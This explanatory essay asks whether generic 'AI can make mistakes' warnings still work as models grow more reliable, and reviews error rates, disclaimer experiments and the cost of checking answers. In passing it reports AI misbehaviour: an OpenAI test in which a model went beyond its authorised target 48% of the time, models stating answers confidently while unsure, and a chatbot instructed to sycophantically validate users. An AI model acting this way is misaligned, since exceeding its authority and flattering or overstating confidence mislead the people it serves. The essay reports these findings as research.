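# Will blanket warnings to distrust AI still work as models become more reliable?

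## What blanket warnings about AI say and how reliable models now are

A blanket warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is worded and displayed the same way whatever the question, the answer or the stakes. The usual wording is "AI can make mistakes." Most people see these warnings beneath a chatbot, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, or beside the AI summary at the top of search results. Schools and employers give similar advice. The warnings became common soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when chatbots often invented facts. Models have since become much more reliable, though unevenly, and it is an open question whether people will keep heeding an unchanging warning once most of the answers are right.

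### Current wording

The companies' notices are short and similar. Gemini, Google's chatbot, has a permanent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it," which the technology site BGR quoted in *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. On the help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which covers the summaries in its search results, Google warns that "AI responses may include mistakes". Further down, it states more bluntly that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Microsoft warns in the terms of use for its chatbot, Copilot, that "it can make mistakes" and that its sources may be unreliable.

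Help pages go into more detail. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to treat ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source" and to verify quotations, data and references. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users not to rely on its chatbot, Claude, as "a singular source of truth" and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. Both pages describe hallucination, the usual name for a fluent, plausible answer with no basis in fact.

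The warnings have changed little over the years, though newer ones tend to add an instruction to check the information. In May 2023, ChatGPT's notice read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023). Google had a small "Check important info" under its AI Overviews in April 2025, and by November it was testing a much larger "Double-check important information", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025).

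Institutions repeat the advice. The University of British Columbia's wiki encourages students, researchers and professionals to treat AI output as a starting point and to verify important claims in scholarly sources. Some employers go further and require checking. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a survey of the American public by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), one respondent reported being "required to check all the responses per my company AI use policies". In *Responsible and safe use*, OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT at work that their company's policies come first.

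### Blanket and specific warnings, trust and reliance

A specific warning varies with the question, the answer or the stakes. The notice under every ChatGPT conversation was a blanket warning, because it appeared whatever the user asked. After a lawyer submitted cases to a court that turned out to be ChatGPT's inventions, some commentators said the lawyer should have read this notice. Willison, writing in 2023, thought it "clearly inadequate" and wanted tips inside the conversation instead. A note that appeared only when users asked for legal precedents, and told them to look up each case, would be a specific warning.

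Some general warnings distinguish between kinds of question. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice, and OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that hallucinations are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are complex or when the answer depends on recent events. But these warnings are on separate pages and don't appear when someone asks a risky question, so readers have to remember and apply the distinctions themselves.

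A warning's effect depends on whether it changes trust or reliance, which researchers treat separately. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of someone or something. Reliance is acting on what the AI produced. The two often differ. For example, a traveller may doubt a chatbot's account of the refund rules for a train ticket and still act on it because the queue at the counter is long. The paper lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. A warning could therefore lower trust, as measured by a questionnaire, without changing behaviour.

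People can rely on AI too much or too little. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, as when a programmer uses AI-written code that contains a security hole. Underreliance means rejecting a right answer or needlessly redoing it, as when a shopper works out a currency conversion by hand after a chatbot has already got it right. Underreliance is harder to notice because nothing breaks and the person loses only time or a benefit they could have had. A blanket warning doesn't help people tell the two situations apart, and someone who fully accepted it would doubt the currency conversion as much as the code.

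### Three jobs of a warning

A warning may be meant to inform people that AI makes errors, to make them check its output, or to protect the issuer if something goes wrong. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as when people know that chatbots make errors but still check nothing. Microsoft's guidance for designers treats getting people to check as the important purpose. Its example page *Google Gemini* presents Gemini's notice as a technique that may reduce overreliance, but cautions that such techniques "can backfire" and that designers should test them with actual users.

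Blanket warnings also serve a legal purpose, since a clause can limit liability even if users never think about it while using the product. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' terms of service, quotes Anthropic's condition that use is "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". Copilot's terms went as far as "for entertainment purposes only", which is not a plausible description of how reliable an office assistant is. Microsoft has conceded that the phrase needs updating, ITPro reported in *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

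### How often models are wrong

An error rate is the share of a model's answers on a given kind of task that are wrong, and reliability is the share that are not wrong. Either figure has to be reported with the task. Most published tests use questions chosen to be difficult, so their results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary person gets a wrong answer.

The measurement closest to everyday use is about a year old. OpenAI made it for the system card of GPT-5.2, the technical report that a company publishes with a new model. It ran thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model with web access grade the replies. AIgazine reported that, for the version that reasons before answering, 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The share of responses with major errors had risen from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8%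 for its successor, GPT-5.1, before falling with GPT-5.2.

The gap between 0.8% and 5.8% comes largely from the length of responses. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with ten claims has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A two-page briefing is therefore more likely to contain an error than a single date from the same model.

Models failed much more often on tests of factual recall in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of questions on SimpleQA Verified, a Google set of short factual questions. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April. The other 29.8% may include questions it declined to answer as well as errors. On a multilingual test based on Wikipedia articles available in only one language, it was wrong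 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison.

When deciding which answers to check, it helps to know whether a model declines when it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) weighs correct recall against invented answers in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Claude Fable 5, released in June, took first place with a score of 40, seven points above the previous leader. But *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first for recall and fifteenth on the measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in a later model, Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently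 while unsure. Models that know more have not reliably been better at admitting what they don't know, and a confident tone remains weak evidence that an answer is right.

OpenAI's newer figures also need careful reading. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance "in cases flagged by users", which lean towards questions on which models have failed before. In the same document, OpenAI similarly cautions that it built its safety tests from difficult cases and that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

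### Unevenness between tasks, tools and models

The best models now do some very hard things almost without error and some routine things much less well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model in September 2026, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates a computer for roughly forty minutes per task. Claude Fable 5 shows a wider gap. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives it 93.18% on graduate-level science questions and 22.8% on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long assignments for AI agents, meaning models that act through software over many steps. (The science figure lets an older model step in where Fable 5's safety rules made it refuse. Counting those refusals as failures cuts it to 55.56%.)

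One reason for the gap is that errors accumulate over the steps of a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a fifty-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this is a rough estimate, but it explains how someone can get nearly faultless answers to their questions for a week and then poor results on the first day they delegate work. A failed task is also often easier to spot than a false date, because the form is not filled in or the program does not run.

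Reliability also varies with tools and subject matter. OpenAI's help page lists web search, data analysis and a research mode as ways to make ChatGPT more accurate, so the same chatbot may be more or less reliable depending on which it uses. In 2025, a BBC study found significant errors in more than half of leading chatbots' answers to questions about the news. About a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes such as wrong dates or numbers, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026). OpenAI's 5.8% figure for GPT-5.2 comes from the same year, but the two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different models and questions and define errors differently.

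An AI agent may know everything a task requires and still do things that nobody authorised. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions in the model's system card that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Still, the warning "AI can make mistakes" would apply equally to both models despite their different results, and "mistakes" does not describe unauthorised actions well.

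### What the public already believes

Most people do not need a warning to know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley and colleagues, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 American adults between May 8 and 14, 2025, representative of the census by age, gender, race, region and income. Asked how often generative AI makes mistakes, 70% answered sometimes, often or very often, 18% rarely, and 2% never. Before the questionnaire mentioned mistakes, only 11% rated AI results very trustworthy.

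Users and non-users of AI were about equally likely to believe that it often makes mistakes, after adjusting for their attitudes. People very familiar with AI had 2.64 times the odds of believing this compared with people unfamiliar with it, which suggests that familiarity with chatbots had not made them complacent, at least by the spring of 2025. Models have improved since then, and opinion may have changed with them.

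If the 2% figure still roughly holds, few people in the United States other than new users still need to be told that AI makes errors. Respondents lacked more detailed knowledge. Some wanted to know what percentage of answers are wrong and which subjects are more reliable, and a blanket warning provides neither. The survey also recorded a dislike of general reminders about mistakes, though people may still heed warnings they dislike.

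### The argument against blanket warnings

The case that these warnings will fail as models improve runs in four steps:

1. Most of the answers that people get from AI will be right.
2. Most warnings will therefore precede no error.
3. People will therefore ignore the warnings or disbelieve them.
4. The errors that remain will therefore pass unchecked.

The claim that most answers will be right looks sound for everyday questions to a leading chatbot. By OpenAI's count, more than nine in ten responses were free of major errors at the end of 2025. The claim is much less secure for obscure facts, and it can still be false for long agent tasks. A person who uses one product for all of these will see the same warning whether errors are rare or common.

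If every answer carries a warning, an error rate of 5.8% means that about 94 warnings in 100 appear beside a response without a major error. At an error rate of 1%, 99 do. Researchers who study alarms call this share the false alarm ratio, though it is debatable whether the term fits here. A fire alarm that rings without a fire gives false information, but "AI responses may include mistakes" is still true next to a correct answer, just as a sign about falling rocks is still true on a day when none fall.

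The third step combines two different predictions. People may stop noticing a warning because they have seen it so often. Psychologists call this habituation, and it would happen even if every warning were accurate. Or people may notice the warning but no longer believe it, because nothing went wrong after earlier ones. This is the cry-wolf effect. The two problems need different remedies, since a new colour or position might win back attention without restoring belief.

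The final step holds only if the warnings were making people check. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had checked AI results at first and, after using it "for an extended period of time", had come to trust them more. By that account, the habit changed because of experience with the answers, not because a warning had lost its effect. If blanket warnings never caused much checking, their decline matters little, and the danger of unchecked errors comes from the models' reliability. Even if a larger share of errors goes unchecked, the harm may not increase, since there would be fewer errors overall; that depends on how bad the remaining ones are.

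## What experiments on AI disclaimers have found

Several randomised experiments have compared people who saw a general AI warning with people who did not. Most found no clear difference in how the two groups used the AI's answers. The main exception was an experiment in which a reminder to verify helped people judge the AI's advice on logic questions, but not on a second task. Blanket warnings may therefore already have little effect, even before models become more reliable. But the experiments were short, and none used the mix of many right answers and a few wrong ones that people now get from a leading chatbot.

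### Medical students and ambiguous cases

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) is the most direct test of the standard wording. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short patient descriptions, each with signs of two conditions, and asked them to choose between the two diagnoses. After each choice, students saw a message, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the other diagnosis, and could switch. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

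Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it, a difference well within chance (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given a switching rate of 15.3% without the warning, the limits of that interval correspond to rates of roughly 8% and 32% with it. The experiment therefore does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction, such as the warning cutting switching by a third.

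Kıyak and colleagues also report the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move from their first answer towards an adviser's. It is the change in the person's answer divided by the gap between the first answer and the advice. If someone guesses that a suitcase weighs 20 kilos, hears 30 from an adviser and settles on 23, they have moved 3 kilos out of a possible 10, so the weight of advice is 0.3. With only two diagnoses available, a student either switched (1) or did not (0), so the average of 0.15 means that students switched 15% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking found an average of 0.30.

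Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students' belief in ChatGPT was already near a "behavioural floor", below which further caution makes little difference. That is plausible, and it limits how far the result applies to other people. The students had medical training and had committed to an answer before the chatbot contradicted it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar rash has no first diagnosis to defend and may accept whatever answer it gives. A warning could reduce that person's trust more, though this experiment can't show whether it would.

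The experiment also measured the chatbot's influence but not overreliance, because the cases were ambiguous and students who switched diagnoses were not making a mistake. The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% in the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

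### Logic questions and jars of beans

People in an online experiment were much more willing to take advice. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 American crowdworkers to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photos of two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers arranged for about half the advice to be bad.

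One group saw a sentence after every piece of advice reminding them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", since the chatbot might not know the full context. For a second group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had been less certain of. A third group got only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves. The control group got plain advice.

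Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, so their choices were no better than chance. A higher ratio means more appropriate reliance, because people followed good advice more often than bad.

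On the LSAT questions, the control group followed good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time, a ratio of 1.17. The group with the disclaimer followed good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 44% of the time, a ratio of 1.62 (p = .04). Neither of the other two interventions improved the ratio significantly. People given those interventions rejected more of the bad advice but also tended to reject more of the good advice.

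The disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars. People who saw it moved less towards the AI's number on average, but they seem to have become warier of advice in general. The share who almost completely adopted a bad estimate fell from 32% to 21%, and the share who did the same with a good estimate fell from 47% to 39%, though the second drop was not statistically significant.

The difference may arise because a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer. Someone who takes the reminder seriously can reread the passage and test the chatbot's argument against it. A photograph of a jar of beans offers much less to check, because many of the beans are hidden. Bo and colleagues also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people told to "verify this information" could only think again. The same reminder might have more effect at home, where people can open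 another website, or it might have none because they don't bother.

The positive result could also easily be chance, since it was one of twelve tests of the ratio and had a p-value of .04. Bo and colleagues compared each of three interventions with the control group on the LSAT questions and on three definitions of reliance for the jars. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right. The finding justifies repeating the test with more questions, but it is not yet good evidence that disclaimers improve judgement.

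The wording and placement of a disclaimer also matter. The one in the LSAT experiment appeared at the end of the advice, in the chatbot's voice, and told people what to do. The footer under a commercial chatbot is outside the conversation and easier to overlook. If the LSAT result holds up, it supports placing an instruction beside the advice but provides less evidence about footers.

### A chatbot tutor in a university course

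A classroom experiment from 2024 gives similar, slightly weaker evidence. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues built a GPT-4 tutor for a databases course at a Canadian university. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor. They answered a question with five options, any number of which could be correct, and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. For a randomly chosen group, the tutor ended every reply with a reminder to verify it. GPT-4 wrote these reminders, so their wording varied a little, but it didn't depend on how likely the reply was to be wrong.

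The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks, and the others lost 0.14 (p = .06). Students who saw the reminders also changed fewer selections, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .19).

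Bo and colleagues conclude that the reminders improved students' performance, and the later LSAT paper cites the classroom result as a reduction in overreliance. The results suggest this but don't establish it. There was clearer evidence that students with the reminders wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = .03). They may have been explaining their problems more carefully, though longer messages are only indirect evidence of more thought. No student mentioned the reminders in the comments afterwards. Some wanted the course's instructors to guarantee the tutor's accuracy, and one wanted any mistakes to count against the tutor "and not on me".

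The tutor's errors were accidental, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with planted mistakes. But the advice was so poor that students did well by ignoring it. The reminders may have made students better at spotting bad explanations, or just less willing to follow any explanation. That general reluctance would have lowered their marks on questions the tutor answered well.

### Trust in the source and belief in the answer

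*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI advice. It separates scepticism, verification and reliance because even people who check an answer may not find the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions compared.

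*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, measured only attitudes. The researchers showed 508 people in Germany a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might suffer. Ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness and of the information's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups. Both differences were less than half the size the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Participants' existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more to their ratings than the disclaimer did.

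Many participants may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a recall question about the chatbot's data sources, but excluding them did not produce a significant effect. The disclaimer may not have failed, because everything the chatbot told the user was correct, and a large fall in credibility would have meant that people were doubting accurate health information. The warning did little to reduce belief in a correct answer, but the experiment can't show whether it would protect people from errors.

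Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the opposite case, in which the content was misleading. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either a neutral article or a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers generated the one-sided article with ChatGPT and then edited it. After reading, participants rated how far they agreed with seven statements on the subject and, separately, how much they trusted AI-generated information.

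One group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", after the article. The disclaimer did not significantly change their trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. For agreement, the data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. For trust, they were only about one and a half times as likely, so it is unclear whether the disclaimer affects trust.

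Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts. Psychologists call this inoculation because it is meant to prepare people to resist a misleading message. The explanation lowered the group's general trust in AI-generated information, but the article persuaded them about as much as it persuaded people who had read no explanation. Blanchard and colleagues cite this result as evidence that scepticism about AI does not necessarily protect people from a particular falsehood.

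The original paper supports that reading less firmly than the review suggests. In a second experiment, with 620 people and a longer explanation, inoculation again reduced trust, but its effect on agreement with the article was inconclusive (p = .07). Agreement did fall when the article was followed by a short correction, which included criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. But in a direct comparison, the correction was not significantly better than inoculation. People who received both agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had never read them.

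Spearing and colleagues suggest that the inoculated readers were suspicious but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. Similarly, someone warned to distrust a chatbot's answer about tax policy, a medicine or a building regulation still needs to know which sentence is wrong. A reader who can't find the error might reasonably fall back on what sounds plausible.

Inoculation worked better in *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a 400-person experiment that used a misleading article exaggerating the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. An explanation of how AI can mislead lowered both trust in AI and belief in the false claims, and adding an educational activity made the effect larger. Neither version completely removed the article's influence. The results may differ from Spearing and colleagues' because people may hold weaker views about nanoparticles than about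 taxes. The explanation ran to several paragraphs, which is a much stronger treatment than the five to ten words of a typical footer.

Longer explanations can also cause people to reject good advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this overreliance, and it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study.

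Some older experiments did find effects. Greussing and colleagues describe one from 2019 in which people who had been made suspicious of a robot newsreader's accuracy found its report less credible and were less inclined to act on it. Spearing and colleagues describe another in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt only a news story that suited their politics, and Republicans only one that didn't. A disclaimer can't be relied on to make readers doubt the errors if its effect depends on whether they like the message.

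### Does a disclaimer raise trust by sounding honest?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that some people read AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, and so trust the system more. If this were common, blanket warnings would do harm even while people still noticed them.

The evidence in the paper is thin. Todkar asked 52 people to each rate about ten short paragraphs on finance, medicine or AI, and collected 378 ratings. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. The claim about honesty comes from open-ended comments, including one from a respondent who felt the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

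The ratings are hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer and at 3.40 when there was a bold one. Many were probably answering some other question, such as how careful they felt in general. Todkar compares trust between topics and between persuasive and neutral wording, but gives no figures for trust with and without a disclaimer, the comparison that the claim about honesty requires. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs also described them as "general information about AI systems", so it was not quite the warning that a chatbot user sees.

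In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Some participants saw a banner above the whole conversation that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."

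This banner lowered participants' moral trust in the chatbot, which covers qualities such as honesty, by 0.18 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. Participants also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. These effects are small, but they run counter to Todkar's prediction that admitting a fault would make a chatbot seem more trustworthy.

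The other experiments found no rise in trust either. In Greussing and colleagues' study, the differences were small, with trust lower in the group that saw the disclaimer. Neither the reminders in the database course nor ChatGPT's own disclaimer in Spearing and colleagues' experiment significantly changed participants' trust in the AI. Todkar's respondents may still have described a real reaction, since an average can hide a minority who find a disclaimer reassuring, but there is no good evidence that this reaction is typical.

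Ibrahim and colleagues also worry that warnings can create "a false sense of protection", and their data support this worry better. After the explicit warnings, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot less, but they remained about as convinced that they had been right in the conflict and were no more willing to repair it. A company or regulator that judged the warning by a trust questionnaire would think it had worked. The estimates don't exclude a small benefit, though. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the confidence intervals for how right people felt reached 0.19 and 0.20 in the helpful direction for the two explicit warnings.

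Sycophancy may also be harder to resist than a factual error. Someone who learns that a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours for a museum has little reason to keep believing them, but most people would like to believe they were right in a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot influenced people partly by making them feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change those feelings. The researchers leave open whether warnings about hallucinations are similarly limited.

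### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to prevent people from becoming emotionally dependent on it or mistaking it for a companion with feelings. Unlike warnings about mistakes, they give no information about accuracy, since a machine can be more accurate than a human adviser. New York and California have passed laws that require some chatbots to give these reminders regularly.

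In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, one group saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on trust, on how understood people felt, or on how they viewed the conflict. That is unsurprising, because the participants already knew they were talking to an AI.

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee describes the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The researchers point to studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions were not human and became attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect a machine not to judge or tease them, and confiding tends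 to deepen attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding lonely people that their one source of support is not human could make them lonelier. They fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in the most extreme cases. They think the risk depends on the conversation, and that the same reminder may be harmless in a less emotional exchange. They want research on when to give reminders and when to pause them.

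This argument rests on related research, and no experiment has yet shown that the reminders cause such harm. Ibrahim and colleagues' null result doesn't rule it out, because they recruited people who had experienced an ordinary dispute, and each conversation lasted only eight turns. The concern also doesn't extend easily to warnings about accuracy, since a note that a chatbot may have got a train time wrong is unlikely to distress anyone.

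### Limits of the experiments

The people in these experiments, including those shown no warning, had probably seen AI warnings before. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more warning. If years of notices have already made people somewhat cautious, removing those notices everywhere might have an effect that experiments like these would not detect.

Most of the designs also gave people little opportunity to check what the AI said. Bo and colleagues asked online participants not to use outside sources, and Greussing and colleagues had participants read a finished conversation, so they couldn't ask questions. In daily life, a warning could work by prompting someone to check a timetable, ask a pharmacist or read the original document. Researchers who record only the final answer can miss that someone checked but didn't find the error. They also can't tell whether a person rejected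 bad advice after checking it or out of general distrust.

The participants' exposure to the warnings was brief, and the quality of the AI content was far from ordinary, as the following comparison shows.

| Experiment | Quality of the AI content | What each participant saw |
|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Always disagreed with the student; no clear right answer | Three cases |
| Bo and colleagues, online | Good about half the time | Four questions |
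| Bo and colleagues, classroom | Often unhelpful or misleading | One assignment |
| Greussing and colleagues | Accurate | One chat transcript |
| Spearing and colleagues, disclaimer test | One-sided | One article |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Always took the user's side | One conversation of eight turns |

In a single session, people don't have time to get used to a warning or to learn that the answers beside it are usually right. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect over time and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users. Their LSAT result could therefore be close to the largest effect such a reminder can have. But the effect could be larger for people who have just been misled by a wrong answer, because they have a reason to take the next warning seriously.

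None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong while keeping the warning the same. Giving bad advice often lets researchers observe enough responses to it without collecting thousands of answers. The LSAT part of Bo and colleagues' experiment produced about 800 answers, roughly half of them after bad advice. At the 5.8% rate of major errors that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2, the researchers would have needed nearly 7,000 answers to observe as many such responses. To find out whether a blanket warning loses its effect as a model improves, they would also have to give different groups models with different error rates and follow those groups for weeks.

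## What a warning is worth when errors become rare

Advice to check AI answers is worth following only if the checks prevent enough harm to justify the time they take. As a model makes fewer errors, each check prevents less harm on average but takes about as long as before. "Always check" can therefore be good advice for one model and a waste of time for its successor, depending on how much harm an error would do.

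### When a check pays for itself

Someone who checks an answer pays the cost of checking, c, every time. They avoid the loss from acting on a wrong answer, L, only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it. If p is the error rate and d is the chance that a check finds an error, checking pays on average when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a wrong answer wastes an hour, as when someone crosses town to a shop that has closed. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check saves 9.6 minutes on average, so "always check" is sound advice. If 2% are wrong, a check saves just under a minute, and someone who follows the advice loses a net minute or so per answer.

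When the stakes are higher, checking is worthwhile at lower error rates. If a wrong answer would waste 3,000 minutes (50 hours), for example by ruining a visa application, checking is worth the time unless the error rate is below about 0.08%. OpenAI found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect, which is ten times that threshold, so the old advice still holds for a decision like this.

The break-even point also depends on how well people check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) estimates d at 0.093 for one clinician who diagnosed patients with an AI's help. With checks that poor, the break-even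 error rate for an hour's loss would be about 36% instead of 4.2%. But the estimate is very rough, because it comes from 38 cases and the clinician with AI got only one more right than the AI alone.

Designers can try to make checks quicker or more effective, but may achieve only one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a set of three user studies from 2026, tested ways of presenting an agent's work to the people overseeing it. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Halving the time for a check halves the break-even error rate, so even an interface that only saves time makes more checks worthwhile.

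Answers can also become harder to check as they become more accurate. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that their linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. People who click through to confirm a correct answer may have to search further. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors and did not reflect what people search for.

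Finding an error is also worth less than L if fixing it takes work. Huang and colleagues' model accounts for this by including the chance that the worker then gets the task right and subtracting the effort of redoing it. If redoing the task takes 15 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, finding an error that would have wasted an hour is worth 39 minutes, and the break-even error rate rises to 6.4%.

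Sometimes the only way to check an AI's answer is to do the whole task oneself. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) calculate that a rational person would then accept the answer even if the AI is less accurate than they are, as long as the gap is no larger than the effort of doing the task divided by the stakes. If the task takes 15 minutes and an error wastes 60 minutes, the gap can be up to 25 percentage points. Someone who would be right 95% of the time therefore loses nothing on average by accepting answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time. Some apparent overreliance may be a sensible use of time.

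### Blanket warnings and flags

A warning on every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. If 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong and all 1,000 carry the warning, the chance that an answer with the warning is wrong is still 2%. In symbols, P(wrong | warning) = P(wrong) = p.

The warning can still help a reader who badly underestimates the error rate. Someone who thinks one answer in 1,000 is wrong, when the true figure is one in ten, will skip checks that would have been worth the time. But the usual wording gives no error rate, so when the share of wrong answers in Oumi's test of AI Overviews fell from 15% to 9%, the warning could not help users judge whether a check was still worth the time.

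A flag that appears on only some answers can do better. If it marks 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, then among 10,000 answers with a 2% error rate, it marks 160 of the 200 wrong answers and 980 of the 9,800 right ones. A flagged answer is wrong about 14% of the time, and an unflagged one about 0.45% of the time. With an hour at stake, a reader should check the flagged answers and accept the rest. Checking only the flagged answers would take 2,280 minutes and save 7,680, while checking all 10,000 would take 20,000 minutes and save only 9,600.

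If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the same flag marks 16 wrong answers and 998 right ones, so only about 1.6% of flagged answers are wrong. The flag still separates wrong answers from right ones as well as before, but there are far fewer wrong answers to mark.

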